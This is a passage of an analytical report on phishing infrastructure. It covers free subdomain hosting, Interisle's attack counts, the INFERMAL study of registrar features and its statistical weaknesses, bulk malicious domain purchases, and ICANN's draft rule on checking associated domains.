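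Opening an account with a web host can be easier than it was at Freenom. Interisle found in 2024 that some hosts did not check the customer's email address, which Freenom required in 2013. Some phishing kits sign up for subdomains automatically, so a limit on sites per account is easy to get around. Free hosting also seems to attract phishers when registrars bundle it with a domain, since Nosyk and colleagues link free services of this kind to 88% more phishing domains.

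A subdomain benefits from the host's reputation and also gets past several common defences. For example, many mail filters treat domains only a few days old as suspicious, but a page created this morning under web.app has a parent domain that is years old.

The security certificate, which encrypts the connection and prevents a browser warning, can also help hide a phishing page from security firms. Certificate issuers record new certificates in public logs, and security firms search those logs for names that imitate banks. But a free host can use a single "wildcard" certificate for every site under its domain, so a new phishing page needs no certificate of its own and its name never appears in the logs. *Phishing in the Noise* (Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta, 2026) studies how well log-based detection works on free hosts, where shared and wildcard certificates are common.

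Blocking is harder too. Blocking all of blogspot.com would cut off a huge number of legitimate blogs, so security firms have to list the phishing pages one at a time. A registry cannot suspend a single subdomain, so only the host can remove one without taking down other sites, and Interisle complains that some hosts pay little attention to abuse reports.

These advantages were already measurable when Saha Roy, Unique and Nilizadeh built a system to find phishing pages made with free website builders (*Phishing in the Free Waters*, 2023). Over six months it found more than 31,400 phishing addresses on Twitter and Facebook, hosted on 17 services. Blocklists and browser protections caught a smaller share of these pages than of ordinary phishing sites, and took longer to do so. When the researchers reported the pages to the companies, some builders removed them promptly, while others were slow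 or left them up. The same was true of the two social networks. The sample covers only links shared on those networks, so it is weak evidence about phishing by email or text message. The services have also changed since then.

### Six years of phishing on subdomains

Domain counts largely miss this kind of phishing, so the table uses Interisle's count of attacks, meaning separate phishing sites that target a brand. It follows the firm's study years, which run from May to April. It covers all the companies Interisle classes as subdomain providers, most of which offer free accounts.

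| Year to April | All phishing attacks | Attacks on subdomains | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 695,000 | 74,315 | 10.7% |
| 2022 | 1,122,579 | 143,506 | 12.8% |
| 2023 | 1,850,392 | 302,086 | 16.3% |
| 2024 | 1,897,952 | 454,948 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | 1,963,390 | 256,026 | 13.0% |
| 2026 | 4,251,720 | 432,990 | 10.2% |

The overall subdomain count fell in 2025 because attacks on Google's services, mainly the blogging site Blogspot, dropped from 258,347 to 30,703. Attacks on all the other hosts combined rose by about 15%. Cloudflare's count more than doubled to 43,857, and attacks on Webflow, a visual tool for building websites, rose from 3,067 to 33,418.

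Interisle describes only a drop in reports for Google and names no new measure behind it. Domain Name Wire's *Report names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (2025) credits Google with reducing the abuse, and Google may well have tightened its controls. But the end of a single campaign could account for about a fifth of Google's drop in reports. The campaign impersonated the Russian energy company Gazprom, used at least 44,461 Blogspot subdomains between December 2023 and April 2024, and had faded by the time the next study year began in May.

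The count rose again in 2026, which Strutt and Piscitello attribute to much heavier use of other providers' subdomains. *Phishing Activity*, on the Cybercrime Information Center website, where Interisle publishes its data, puts the total at 432,990, 69% more than the original figure for 2025. A later comparison by the Center lowers the 2025 figure to 202,585, which would make the increase 114%.

Phishing attacks overall rose by 117% in the same year, so on either figure the share on subdomains was flat or falling. That share has since fallen further, to about 7% between May and July 2026, when the Cybercrime Information Center recorded 102,947 subdomain attacks. Free hosting is still a large source of phishing sites, but phishers have kept buying domains. They used nearly 2.3 million maliciously registered domains in the year to April 2026, almost twice as many as the year before.

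Hosts can act together against abuse by sharing a blocklist. The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a network of computers that store and share copies of files, which most people reach through "gateway" websites. Phishing on IPFS rose from 1,475 attacks in the year to April 2023 to 19,387 in the next, then fell to 7,898. Gateway operators had begun refusing to serve files on a common list of harmful content. Interisle doesn't claim that the list caused the fall, but most victims can't reach a phishing page that no gateway will serve.

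### AI website builders

An AI website builder writes the code for a page from a description and can publish it on a subdomain. According to Strutt and Piscitello, Vercel's builder, v0.dev, can produce copies of a brand's pages with working login forms. The same company therefore supplies both the copying tool and the free address.

Interisle counted 21,442 phishing attacks hosted on vercel.app in the year to April 2025, up from 5,663. It is unclear how many of those pages were made with the AI tool, because the count includes everything under vercel.app, and a phisher can upload a page from an ordinary kit. In its case study, Interisle explains Vercel's appeal by the free hosting and the freedom to choose a misleading name. Webflow's count rose faster over the same period, so AI is not necessary to explain the growth at Vercel.

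Since kits already make it easy to copy a well-known bank, an AI builder probably makes more difference for targets that no kit covers, such as a small credit union or a local employer. It could also write different code for every copy, making it harder for security firms to recognise a page from earlier ones.

However, the company behind an AI builder receives a request for a bank's login page before the page exists, while a registrar sees only a name and a payment. The company could refuse the request or hold the finished page for review. Interisle records no new checks by Vercel in response to the abuse. It advises subdomain providers in general to screen sign-ups for false information, vet customers who want many accounts, and close all of a phisher's accounts when they discover one.

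### Did Freenom's users move to free hosting?

*Phishing Trends May July 2023*, from Interisle's Cybercrime Information Center, describes subdomains as free replacements for Freenom's domains and reports an 85% increase in phishing attacks that used them. The timing fits a move from Freenom to subdomains, and phishers who had been using free names would naturally look for other free ones.

The longer record gives less support to the idea that large numbers of phishers moved to free hosting, which would probably have sped up the growth in attacks on subdomains. These attacks nearly doubled in the year to April 2022, when Freenom was open, and more than doubled in the following year, when it was open for most of the time. In the first full year without Freenom, growth slowed to 51%.

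Google also accounts for all of that year's increase. Attacks on its services rose by about 170,000, while the total for all subdomain providers rose by about 153,000. The count at the other providers fell by 8%, with declines at the free hosts DuckDNS, Hostinger and Replit. It would be odd, though possible, for Freenom's users to have all chosen Google over the other free hosts.

The Gazprom campaign made up more than a quarter of Google's increase, and nothing in Interisle's account connects it to Freenom. The campaign's operators also used at least 271 .shop domains. In the example Interisle traced, a Blogspot link led to a phishing page on a .shop domain they had bought. Because they used free subdomains alongside paid domains, even a real rise in subdomain attacks does not show that phishers had stopped buying domains.

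The evidence for displacement is much weaker here than in China, where registration dates showed the switch to .ru. The Freenom figures are totals for each type of resource and do not track individual phishers from one type to another. Researchers could test for displacement by looking for the same phishing kits, or the same addresses for receiving stolen passwords, on Freenom domains in 2022 and on free subdomains in 2023.

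Some of Freenom's users almost certainly moved to free hosting, but the number is unknown, and Interisle inferred from timing alone that it was large. The move to cheap generic domains is also an inference, though a stronger one, because malicious registrations rose by 21% in the year after Freenom closed. Phishers who wanted their own domain could still get one for a dollar or two, and many evidently bought one.

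## Which registrar features go with phishing: the INFERMAL study

When Freenom closed, phishers lost free names, easy sign-up and a lenient registrar at the same time, so we can't tell from its closure how much each mattered. In INFERMAL, a study funded by ICANN, Nosyk and colleagues tried to separate such influences by comparing dozens of registrars. They found more phishing where registrars gave discounts or let software place orders, and less where buyers had to meet conditions or confirm their contact details. The best-known figure, a 401% increase in phishing with automated ordering, is one of the less reliable results. The effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero when the comparison includes honest buyers.

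### How the researchers built the data

Nosyk and colleagues started with 534,000 phishing addresses that three blocklists reported between August 2023 and January 2024. These came from about 108,000 domains. The researchers removed link shorteners and free subdomain services, then kept only domains that reached a blocklist within 90 days of registration and that a registrar or registry disabled within a month of the listing. Both conditions help exclude hacked sites, whose domains a registrar should normally leave alone. About 28,000 maliciously registered domains remained, from 157 registrars.

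The researchers also used TLD-List, a price comparison service that covers 75 registrars and updates its prices every three hours, to find out what each registrar was offering on the day of the sale. They could use only 31 of the 157 registrars, which cut the sample to 14,474 domains under 165 top-level domains. For comparison, they drew about 15,400 benign domains registered in the same months through 38 registrars, in proportion to each registrar's market share.

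They then collected 73 features, from prices and payment methods to takedown times, and tested some of them by hand. For example, they tried to open accounts with an email address that had no @ sign, and they put names such as facebook-login-page in the shopping cart. Only two registrars refused the brand names. Another registrar automatically recommended facebook-login-page.company as suitable for an official Facebook login page.

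Many of the features overlapped, so the team merged or dropped them until 14 remained. It combined 14 kinds of registration restriction into one variable and used another to record whether software could order domains or open accounts.

### Two models and how to read them

Model 1 is a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary much more than chance alone would explain. It estimates how many malicious domains to expect for each of 1,066 pairs of a registrar and a top-level domain. The counts varied widely, with 1,807 malicious domains among NameSilo's .top names and 148 for the twentieth-largest pair.

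Model 2 is a multilevel logistic regression on individual domains. It estimates the odds that a domain is malicious, meaning the number of malicious domains for every benign one, and gives each registrar and top-level domain its own baseline.

If a feature's coefficient in Model 1 is *b*, one more unit of that feature multiplies the expected count of malicious domains by *e* to the power *b*, with the other 13 features held constant. The coefficient for a dollar of discount is 0.40, and e^0.40 is about 1.49, so each extra dollar goes with 49% more malicious domains. The coefficient for restrictions is −1.005, which gives a multiplier of 0.37, or 63% fewer domains. An increase of 401% means about five times as many domains.

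The same arithmetic turns Model 2's coefficients into changes in the odds:

| Feature | Malicious domains (Model 1) | Odds that a domain is malicious (Model 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated ordering or account creation | +401% | +13%, not significant |
| Free DNS service | +205% | +16%, not significant |
| Free web hosting | +88% | +22%, not significant |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% | +1.3% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% | +26%, not significant |
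| Each dollar off the ordinary price | +6.6% | about zero, not significant |
| Registration restrictions | −63% | −19% |
| Email or phone validation before purchase | −70% | +3%, not significant |
| Bank transfer accepted | −74% | −10%, not significant |
| Free security certificates | −81% | −21%, not significant |

All the Model 1 figures in the table are statistically significant. The table leaves out four features, two of which, takedown time and bulk search, are discussed below. The other two, accepting digital wallets and blocking suspicious names, had no significant effect in either model. The result for blocking means little, since only two registrars blocked any names.

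### The 49% belongs to discounts

Model 1 in the INFERMAL study treats price and discount as separate variables. Each dollar of discount goes with 49% more malicious domains, while a dollar off the ordinary price goes with only 6.6% more. (The published coefficient for price, −0.0676, gives a slightly higher 7%.) People often mistakenly apply the 49% to price. The INFERMAL report's own abstract does this when it links each dollar off registration fees to 49% more malicious domains, and M3AAWG, an anti-abuse industry group, repeated the claim in almost the same words. Nosyk's later summary for the Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* gives the two figures separately, as do the slides that Nosyk and colleagues prepared for a conference in May 2025.

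The error becomes serious when a registry uses the figure to set prices, because the percentages compound with each dollar. A registry that raised its ordinary price by $5 would expect 86% fewer malicious domains if it used the 49% figure, but only 29% fewer if it used the correct coefficient. Even the 29% estimate is optimistic, since it treats the association as a cause.

It is odd that discounts matter so much more than price. A phisher who won't renew pays the same $9 whether that is the ordinary price or a dollar off $10, so the discount variable probably reflects something besides what the phisher pays. Promotions may be easier to find, or registrars may run them mainly on the top-level domains they most want to sell in volume.

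### What separates phishers from honest buyers

Model 1 contains no honest buyers, so it cannot be used to check whether a feature that attracts phishers also attracts everybody else. In Model 2, only discounts and restrictions separated phishers from honest buyers.

The result for discounts is much weaker than in Model 1. A $10 discount raises the odds that a domain is malicious by about 14%, whereas in Model 1 the same discount would be associated with 53 times as many malicious domains. If discounts had attracted phishers on that scale without attracting more honest buyers, the odds would have risen by a similar factor. Most of the Model 1 figure probably reflects discounted domains selling well to everyone.

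Price was not significant in Model 2, although malicious domains were much cheaper on average. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) gives average prices of $4.71 for malicious domains and $8.62 for benign ones. Nearly half of the malicious domains cost $2 or less. Prices differ mainly from one top-level domain to another, and Model 2 attributes part of that difference to each top-level domain's own baseline, so the result doesn't show that phishers are indifferent to price.

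High prices evidently don't deter some phishers, since the sample includes usps.bar at $69 and support-fb.sh at $59.99. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that price matters less to phishers who have a supply of stolen cards.

Payment methods did not distinguish phishers from honest buyers either. Registrars that took cryptocurrency had more phishing in Model 1, but honest buyers used those registrars as well. The study recorded only which payment methods a registrar accepted, not how anyone paid. Credit cards were available for 99.7% of the malicious registrations, so a phisher at a registrar that took Bitcoin may well have used a stolen card. Christian Dawson, who heads a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, concludes in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse* that only the companies' own data can show how criminals pay.

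The terms attached to a payment method may matter more than the method itself. Porkbun accepted several cryptocurrencies during the study but warned buyers that it might verify their identity, and it sold only 167 of the 14,474 malicious domains. This is only one registrar, and a fair comparison would have to account for its size. Porkbun has since handed its cryptocurrency payments to another company and removed the warning.

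### Does automated ordering attract phishers?

Many discounts come with a quota, and 4,423 of the malicious domains had a reduced price that was valid for only one domain. A phisher who wants a hundred domains at that price needs a hundred accounts. If software can open the accounts as well as order the domains, each account takes less time to set up, and the quota would probably limit the phisher much less. Four of the 31 registrars allowed automated account creation, and 12 allowed automated ordering.

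Nosyk and colleagues say only that attackers may have exploited APIs in this way, but ICANN states it as fact. Elsewhere in the same document, ICANN acknowledges that the data often cannot show whether a buyer used the API or any other feature the registrar offered. A phishing domain bought by hand from a registrar with an API therefore still counts towards the 401%.

A bigger problem is that none of the 14 features in Model 1 measures how many domains a registrar sells. A large registrar will have more malicious domains than a small one even if its customers are no worse, and large registrars probably have more reason to build an API. The earlier model that linked free registration to 331 times as many phishing domains did adjust for size. Model 2 accounts for size by drawing benign domains in proportion to market share, and in that model the API's effect falls to 13%, with a 95% confidence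 interval from about −8% to +38%.

That does not show that APIs are harmless, because a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Each registrar either offers an API or does not, so the comparison in Model 2 is between 38 registrars rather than 29,890 domains.

The same shortage affects Model 1, where the 1,066 pairs come from a few dozen companies. All of a company's pairs share its API policy, so they are not independent evidence, and the true uncertainty is larger than the published uncertainty. NameSilo alone sold two fifths of the malicious domains. If criminals prefer it for some other reason, such as its reputation among them, the features it happens to offer will still look attractive to phishers.

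In its clarifications, ICANN describes the 401% as a correlation that holds other factors constant and would change if researchers altered the model's inputs. ICANN also says that no single feature determines abuse and that the risk comes from low cost, automation and weak verification together. That is plausible, but neither model tests it, because both estimate a separate effect for each feature and have no term for combinations, such as an API together with a discount.

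GoDaddy could provide a better test than the regression. Its API was open to all customers during the study, but by June 2024 it had limited some functions to customers who held a minimum number of domains or paid for a discount membership. Comparing abuse at GoDaddy before and after that change, with similar registrars as a control, would remove most of the differences between companies that confound the regression. Nosyk and colleagues mention the change but do not determine its effect.

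Even so, ICANN recommends limiting API access to known, vetted customers. Murphy (2026) reports that INFERMAL also helped prompt ICANN's policy work on automated registration. The registrars' representative body, RrSG (2025), has supported developing a policy on unrestricted APIs that takes customers' rights into account.

### Restrictions, identity checks and honest customers

Restrictions are the only kind of check with a significant effect in both models. In its clarifications, ICANN attributes the 63% reduction to registrars that use identity verification, registration delays or "know your business customer" procedures. But the restrictions variable combines 14 conditions, including a local address, a minimum age, ties to a region and membership of a profession. Only one is a requirement to show identification, and none is a delay.

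The distinction matters to anyone using the figure as evidence for identity checks. Phishers have little use for a name under .abogado, which is reserved for lawyers, even if its registry checks credentials loosely. Such domains lower the count for restricted names, but they don't show what would happen if every .com buyer had to send a passport. ICANN also points out that .dk and .cn both require identity verification, but .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused top-level domains. Paperwork drove spammers away from .cn in 2009, but it evidently did not protect the domain permanently.

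The results hardly support the claim, made by both ICANN and Nosyk, that restrictions do not seem to deter honest customers. Model 2 measures the ratio of malicious to benign domains, so lower odds mean only that restrictions deter phishers more than they deter other customers. If malicious registrations fall by 63% and the odds by only 19%, honest registrations must also fall, by about 54%. This estimate is rough because it combines two different models.

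However, the 19% may be wrong. A logistic model has a fixed residual variance of about 3.29, but the published table for Model 2 gives 0.13, which looks like the output of an ordinary linear model. If the researchers did fit a linear model, the coefficient for restrictions, −0.21, means a fall of 21 percentage points in the share of malicious domains. An even split between malicious and benign would become 29 to 71, so the odds of a domain being malicious would be 59% lower, and honest registrations would be down by only a tenth. The same features are significant under both readings, but the estimated drop in honest registrations is very different, so INFERMAL is poor evidence of how large that drop is.

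The 70% reduction for email or phone validation needs similar caution. Of the 31 registrars, 26 sent a confirmation email and only six checked that a phone number worked. Disposable email addresses are easy to get, so a confirmation link probably doesn't keep out most phishers. Validation also made no measurable difference in Model 2. Registrars that check contact details early may have less phishing because they are more careful in other ways the researchers did not measure.

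### Results that make little sense as causes

In Model 1, free security certificates are associated with 81% fewer malicious domains. The offer itself seems unlikely to drive phishers away, since they want certificates and can get free ones elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues mention the risk of detection through public certificate logs, but a phisher worried about that could decline the offer. More likely, the few registrars that offer free certificates differ from the rest in some other way.

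Bulk search, which lets a customer check many names at once, also has an unexpectedly negative coefficient, −0.0003 for each name a customer can search for. Some registrars allow searches for 5,000 names, and the coefficient implies that they would have nearly 80% fewer malicious domains than a registrar with no bulk search. Nosyk and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attackers favour features that enable bulk registration, and they may be right despite this result.

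If Model 1 can produce such results for certificates and bulk search, its other coefficients may be equally misleading, including those that match expectations. The estimate for free web hosting is especially fragile because free hosting was available for only 254 of the 14,474 malicious domains. Free certificates were available for only 235, so both estimates depend on very few registrars.

The sample also leaves out some of the registrars that phishers used most. Gname and NiceNIC ranked third and fourth by number of malicious domains, with more than 1,900 each out of 28,000, but neither is among the 31 registrars in the final sample. NiceNIC has since risen to second place in Interisle's ranking, with 97,774 malicious phishing registrations in the year to April 2025, though it managed only 140,839 domains at the end of that period. A later three-month count, the Cybercrime Information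 Center's *Phishing Activity in Domain Registrars, November 1, 2025* (2026), found 55,244 phishing domains at Gname. The features that attract phishers to these two registrars could be quite different from those that matter at GoDaddy or Namecheap.

A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Exposing the Roots of DNS Abuse* (2025), appeared at CCS, a leading computer security conference. Peer review is some reassurance about the data and methods, but the study is still a comparison of registrars at one point in time, not an experiment. The results for discounts and restrictions deserve more weight than the others because they still hold in the comparison with honest buyers.

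### Why faster takedowns may not deter phishers

Nosyk and colleagues also reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars and compared them with domains they had not reported. After being blocklisted, the reported domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average and the others for 61. The complaints probably made no difference because the registrars were already following the blocklists or somebody else had complained first.

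Median takedown times ranged from a few minutes at three registrars to nearly four and a half hours at the slowest. Phishers did not seem to prefer the slower registrars. In Model 1, longer uptimes went with slightly fewer malicious domains. Earlier research by Korczyński and others, which Nosyk and colleagues cite, found no correlation between how quickly companies respond and how much abuse they have.

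This makes sense given how phishing campaigns run. In Oest and colleagues' data, detection came about nine hours after the first victim, so a phisher has usually collected some passwords before a takedown can begin. Blocklisting then makes the domain nearly worthless, so suspending it an hour later does little more to hurt the phisher, and it doesn't raise the price of the next domain. A check before purchase makes every domain harder to buy, including replacements, and it applies before there are any victims. ICANN therefore favours deterring phishers at registration over faster enforcement.

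However, the one-hour average is far below what other researchers have found. The DNS Research Federation tracked phishing and malware reports from September 2024 to May 2025. Registries and registrars acted on 13% of them within 24 hours at the start and 20% by the end. Phishing takedowns took nine days on average, not far from the 11.5 days Lim and colleagues found. NiceNIC (2026) says its own response time averaged two days in April 2026 and that it suspended 79.1% of the domains in that month's complaints.

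Some of the gap comes from what each team counted. The DNS Research Federation counts a domain again if it is reported again on a later day, which gives more weight to domains that stay up. It also doesn't describe how it separates hacked sites from domains that criminals bought, if it does so at all, and a registrar often has good reason not to suspend a hacked site. The NetBeacon Institute finds that 80% to 90% of reported domains stop being a problem within a month, but that figure probably includes action by web hosts. Such action is hard to verify. Bunton (2026), of NetBeacon, notes that an error page may mean the host has closed the account, or only that it is blocking visitors from the researcher's location.

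INFERMAL's selection rule is also part of the explanation. The researchers kept only domains that a registrar or registry had disabled within a month, which excluded the slowest cases from the average. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because it would have allowed takedowns after two or three weeks, and the longest in the comparison took less than 18 hours.

The rule also causes a problem for the finding on deterrence. If a registrar ignores complaints for months, its malicious domains drop out of the count, so it appears to have little abuse. That alone could make longer uptimes correlate with fewer malicious domains. INFERMAL therefore gives reasonable evidence that phishers don't care whether a registrar acts within minutes or hours, but it cannot show that they don't care whether it acts within an hour or not at all. The improvement at .tk after its registrar let trusted partners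 shut down phishing sites suggests that they do care about that.

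## Bulk buying, and the proposal to withhold automated ordering from new customers

INFERMAL recorded which registrars offered an API but could not determine which buyers used one. Purchase times provide some indirect evidence, since thousands of domain names bought close together would not have been entered by hand. Interisle examined the generic domains created in 2025 and estimated that criminals had bought most of the harmful ones in bulk. ICANN is working on two rules aimed at such buyers. One would require registrars to look for related domains once they have confirmed that a domain is malicious. The other would withhold high-volume ordering from new customers until they had earned some trust.

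### A tenth of new domains, or perhaps a fifth

According to Interisle Consulting Group's *Submission of Interisle research report* (2026), buyers registered 84,961,989 generic domains in 2025, and 8,496,811 of these (10%) had appeared on a blocklist by 18 May 2026. The firm judges that about 98% of the listed domains were bought for abuse rather than hacked later.

It also projects that the true number of malicious purchases was close to 16.8 million, or 20%. The projection has two steps:

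- **Late listings:** some attackers leave domains idle for months, so blocklists will keep adding names from 2025. Interisle assumes that another 2% of the year's domains will be listed by the end of 2026, which brings the total to about 10.1 million.
- **Missed domains:** ICANN's researchers had found that for every three new domains on a blocklist, the same batches contained about two more that no list had caught. Adding two thirds to 10.1 million gives 16.8 million.

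The first step seems cautious, since blocklists added 2.32 million domains from 2024 in the second half of 2025. The second is more doubtful. Interisle searched for unlisted relatives of blocklisted domains under .loan, .pink and .gift and found 41%, 38% and 63% more, all below the two thirds it used for the projection. Those rates would give 13.9 to 16.5 million domains. The steps may also count some domains twice, because some late listings will be relatives that the second step also adds. But ICANN's researchers excluded batches of more than 1,000 domains, so their ratio may be too low.

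Dawson objects in CircleID that even the 10% includes many domains that blocklist providers do not tag with a particular kind of abuse. He adds that a mail filter can block a domain on moderate suspicion because a mistake is easy to undo, whereas suspending a domain takes down every website and mailbox that depends on it. Aaron replies for Interisle in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that the untagged domains often lead to phishing, malware or scams. Scams are illegal even though ICANN's contracts do not count them as abuse.

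The 10% is therefore a fair estimate of the share of new domains that security firms think people should avoid, but it is less useful for estimating the share that a registrar would have grounds to suspend. For example, one buyer registered at least 350,000 .bond names in 2025, apparently for an advertising network that unrelated criminals then used to spread malware.

### Five registrars sold half of them

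The table shows the five registrars that sold the most malicious domains, using Interisle's count of listings up to 30 April 2026.

| Registrar | New domains in 2025 | Blocklisted and malicious | Share of its new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynadot | 4,900,809 | 1,029,018 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2,481,620 | 997,771 | 40.2% |
| Namecheap | 10,204,514 | 816,805 | 8.0% |
| NameSilo | 3,028,042 | 621,268 | 20.5% |
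| GoDaddy | 12,369,981 | 586,799 | 4.7% |

Together they sold about half of all malicious domains, which is only moderately above their 39% share of all new domains. GoDaddy and Namecheap are on the list mainly because they are so large. Dynadot, Gname and NameSilo sold only an eighth of new domains but almost a third of the malicious ones. Among registrars with at least 10,000 malicious domains, NiceNIC had the highest rate, with 87.6% of its new domains ending up on a blocklist.

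### What counts as a batch

Interisle estimates that criminals bought in bulk 7.3 million (88%) of the 8.3 million domains blocklisted by the end of April. It defines a batch as at least ten blocklisted domains registered through the same registrar, with no more than ten minutes between one registration and the next. The domains in a batch usually also share a naming pattern and nameservers (the computers that direct traffic for a domain), and Interisle checks large batches for both.

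Interisle regards 88% as an undercount because its method misses unlisted domains, small batches and purchases spread over a longer time. But the ten-minute rule can also group purchases by unrelated buyers. Dynadot sold a malicious domain every 31 seconds on average, so even if a different person had bought each one, the gaps between sales would rarely have reached ten minutes. At a registrar that large, the evidence for a common buyer has to come from the domain names and nameservers.

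ICANN's researchers used a stricter method in a study published in October 2026. They started with newly registered domains that reached blocklists in one week of September 2025, about 4,000 a day (OSIR's *ICANN*, 2026). They then looked for other domains that shared a registrar and nameservers with these and were created within seconds or hours of them, or that began working on the same server within hours of them. A second filter compared the names. They found at least one related domain for 56.4% of the malicious ones. Bulk buying is therefore common by either method, though the 88% figure may be too high.

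The largest batch Interisle found was 10,848 .bond names, which the Japanese registrar GMO registered between 18:02:02 and 23:20:38 on 25 November 2025. The names were meaningless strings of letters and numbers, which software had evidently generated. Interisle gives the rate as 106 domains a minute, but its count and times work out to about 34.

Even 34 registrations a minute means one every 1.8 seconds, for over five hours. That pace is hard to explain unless the buyer used some kind of software, but it doesn't prove that they used an API, because a script can also fill in a web form. GMO was selling .bond names for 114 yen at the time, about $0.75, so the batch would have cost roughly $8,100. If one account bought all the names, the cost of opening it added almost nothing to the price of each.

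GMO registered more than a million .bond names in November and December. Blocklists did not start adding them faster until late March, so a registrar that waited for listings would have had no reason to act for four months, even though the pattern of the orders was visible on the first evening.

### Criminals who pay with real money

Interisle argues that many criminals buy domains with money that the registrar gets to keep, although investigators often assume that they use stolen cards. For a few days after a sale, normally five, a registrar can delete a domain and get refunds from the registry and ICANN. If most malicious purchases were fraudulent, registrars would lose money to chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed payment back from the seller, and would delete many more domains during the refund period. But deletions appear to be far below the level at which ICANN's penalties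 for excessive deletion begin.

The low number of deletions is weak evidence by itself. Many cardholders notice an unfamiliar charge only when they read their monthly statement, and by then the registrar can no longer get a refund by deleting the domain. Interisle's other argument is stronger. If these customers consistently caused losses, registrars would presumably raise prices or change how they sell. Gname sold 881,225 domains in 4,221 malicious batches, and it could hardly have absorbed chargebacks on most of them.

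This is consistent with Nosyk and colleagues' suspicion that some phishers use stolen cards. A phisher who buys one expensive name for a fake postal site can use a stolen card once and disappear, but someone who needs tens of thousands of names a month depends on a registrar that will keep selling to them. Interisle does not have payment records and says the question needs more study.

If the large buyers pay with their own money, a price rise should affect them more than it affects users of stolen cards. The batch of .bond names would have cost $108,480 at $10 each. Checking that a payment clears would be much less useful, because it shows only that the buyer has money. Interisle mentions cryptocurrency and gift cards as payment methods that may pass a registrar's fraud checks. FUNNULL, a network that supplies infrastructure to scammers, kept buying from American registrars after the US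 government imposed sanctions on it in May 2025.

Payment details still help connect accounts. Ten accounts that use the same card probably have the same owner, even if the registrar doesn't know who that is.

### Why a registrar may tolerate such customers

Criminals buy domains in volume and keep coming back for more. Aaron notes that the registrar and registry are paid at registration and do not have to refund a criminal whose domain they later suspend. A criminal who never renews is still a poor customer in one sense, because registrars often sell the first year cheaply and hope to profit from renewals. Only 0.5% of .bond domains due for renewal in 2025 were renewed.

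Sales targets can make these buyers more attractive. Registries offer some registrars rebates for reaching a certain volume, so a registrar that is 10,000 names short of its target might gain from a batch on which it makes no profit. Registries also want to show growth. In January 2025 the number of generic domains grew by 408,000, but it would have fallen without malicious purchases, as 723,000 of the domains created that month later appeared on a blocklist.

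Even a registrar that earns nothing from criminals has to pay for staff to screen orders, and it may lose honest customers who dislike the delay. If it doesn't screen orders, scam victims bear most of the cost. Interisle calls this a negative externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders.

This explains why tolerating abuse could be profitable, but it does not show that any particular registrar knowingly tolerates it. The terms of discounts and rebates are mostly confidential. The top-level domain .xyz is also evidence that growth does not require much abuse. It almost doubled in 2025, from 4.4 million to 8.7 million domains, and only 3.8% of its new registrations were blocklisted as malicious.

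### Looking for the rest of the batch

ICANN's contracts require registrars to act when they have evidence that a domain is being used for abuse, but not to examine the same customer's other domains. An attacker who loses one name can therefore keep using the rest. Interisle traced one case in which somebody registered 442 .pink names through a single registrar to phish Telegram users. Every name began with "teleg", followed by four random letters. Blocklists included 77 of them, and only 34 had been suspended after several months.

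On 11 December 2025, the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops ICANN's policy for generic domains, voted to start two policy processes. The one on associated-domain checks began first, and GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) set out a draft in August. Its main requirements are:

- **Trigger:** a registrar must run a check when it has actionable evidence that a domain is being used for phishing, malware or another form of abuse that its contract covers. Hacked domains do not count.
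- **Search:** the registrar must look for related domains using information it can reasonably access, such as the customer account, naming patterns and shared nameservers. It does not have to contact other registrars.
- **Timing:** the registrar must act promptly, but there is no fixed deadline.
- **Records:** the registrar must have a written procedure and be able to show ICANN that it carried out the check.

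A connection to a malicious domain would not be enough to justify suspending another domain. The registrar would have to assess the evidence about each related domain and choose a proportionate response. This protects honest customers but may leave many malicious domains in place. Under the draft, registrars would check whether related domains are being used for abuse, but thousands of names in a new batch may not be in use yet. The commentary refers more broadly to domains registered for the purpose of abuse, so whether unused names are covered will depend heavily on the final wording.

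Covering only one registrar leaves another gap, since a buyer can spread a batch of domains over several. ICANN's committee of governments has encouraged registrars to share information, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*.

It is also unclear how much damage the checks would prevent. ICANN's October study found related domains for more than half of the malicious ones, but only 4.6% of the sample could have been detected earlier with current data processing, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*. Registrars should be able to catch more of them early, because they can see account, payment and connection details as soon as an order arrives, while the researchers had only public data.

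### Objections to the checks, and what happened after the comments

The main worry is that registrars will link unrelated customers, since customers of the same reseller may share nameservers and customers of a privacy service may share contact details. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* describes broad support for the checks but repeated calls for limits. One commenter, Fatima Cambronero, wanted ICANN to separate the evidence for starting a check, for linking another domain, and for acting against that domain. Internet providers asked ICANN to measure how often registrars make mistakes and later restore domains.

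OSIR, a registrar that markets itself to users of AI, points out that the signals in ICANN's October study look much like ordinary automation. OSIR has a commercial interest in automated orders, but the point is reasonable. A company that registers its new brand under twenty top-level domains may also buy similar names within seconds and put them on the same nameservers. Under the draft rule, this pattern alone would not start a check, because the registrar first needs evidence against one of the domains.

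Civil-liberties groups also want a way to appeal. An article in CircleID argues that people whose domains are suspended need a clear process for challenging the decision, and protection for privacy and free expression. The GNSO working group responded on privacy that registrars should use the minimum information necessary and obey applicable law. Some of its members replied that the law gives little protection in some countries.

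The working group left appeals out of the policy. ICANN's *2026-05-11 DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP1 WG* (2026) records that members wanted to refer the subject to the GNSO Council for future work. ICANN's contracts do not require registrars to offer an appeal against suspension for abuse, and Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber* reports that registries and registrars see no need for such a requirement. The lack of one is hard to defend if registrars are about to examine many more domains, because even a low error rate would then affect more honest customers, who could complain only to the registrar that made the mistake.

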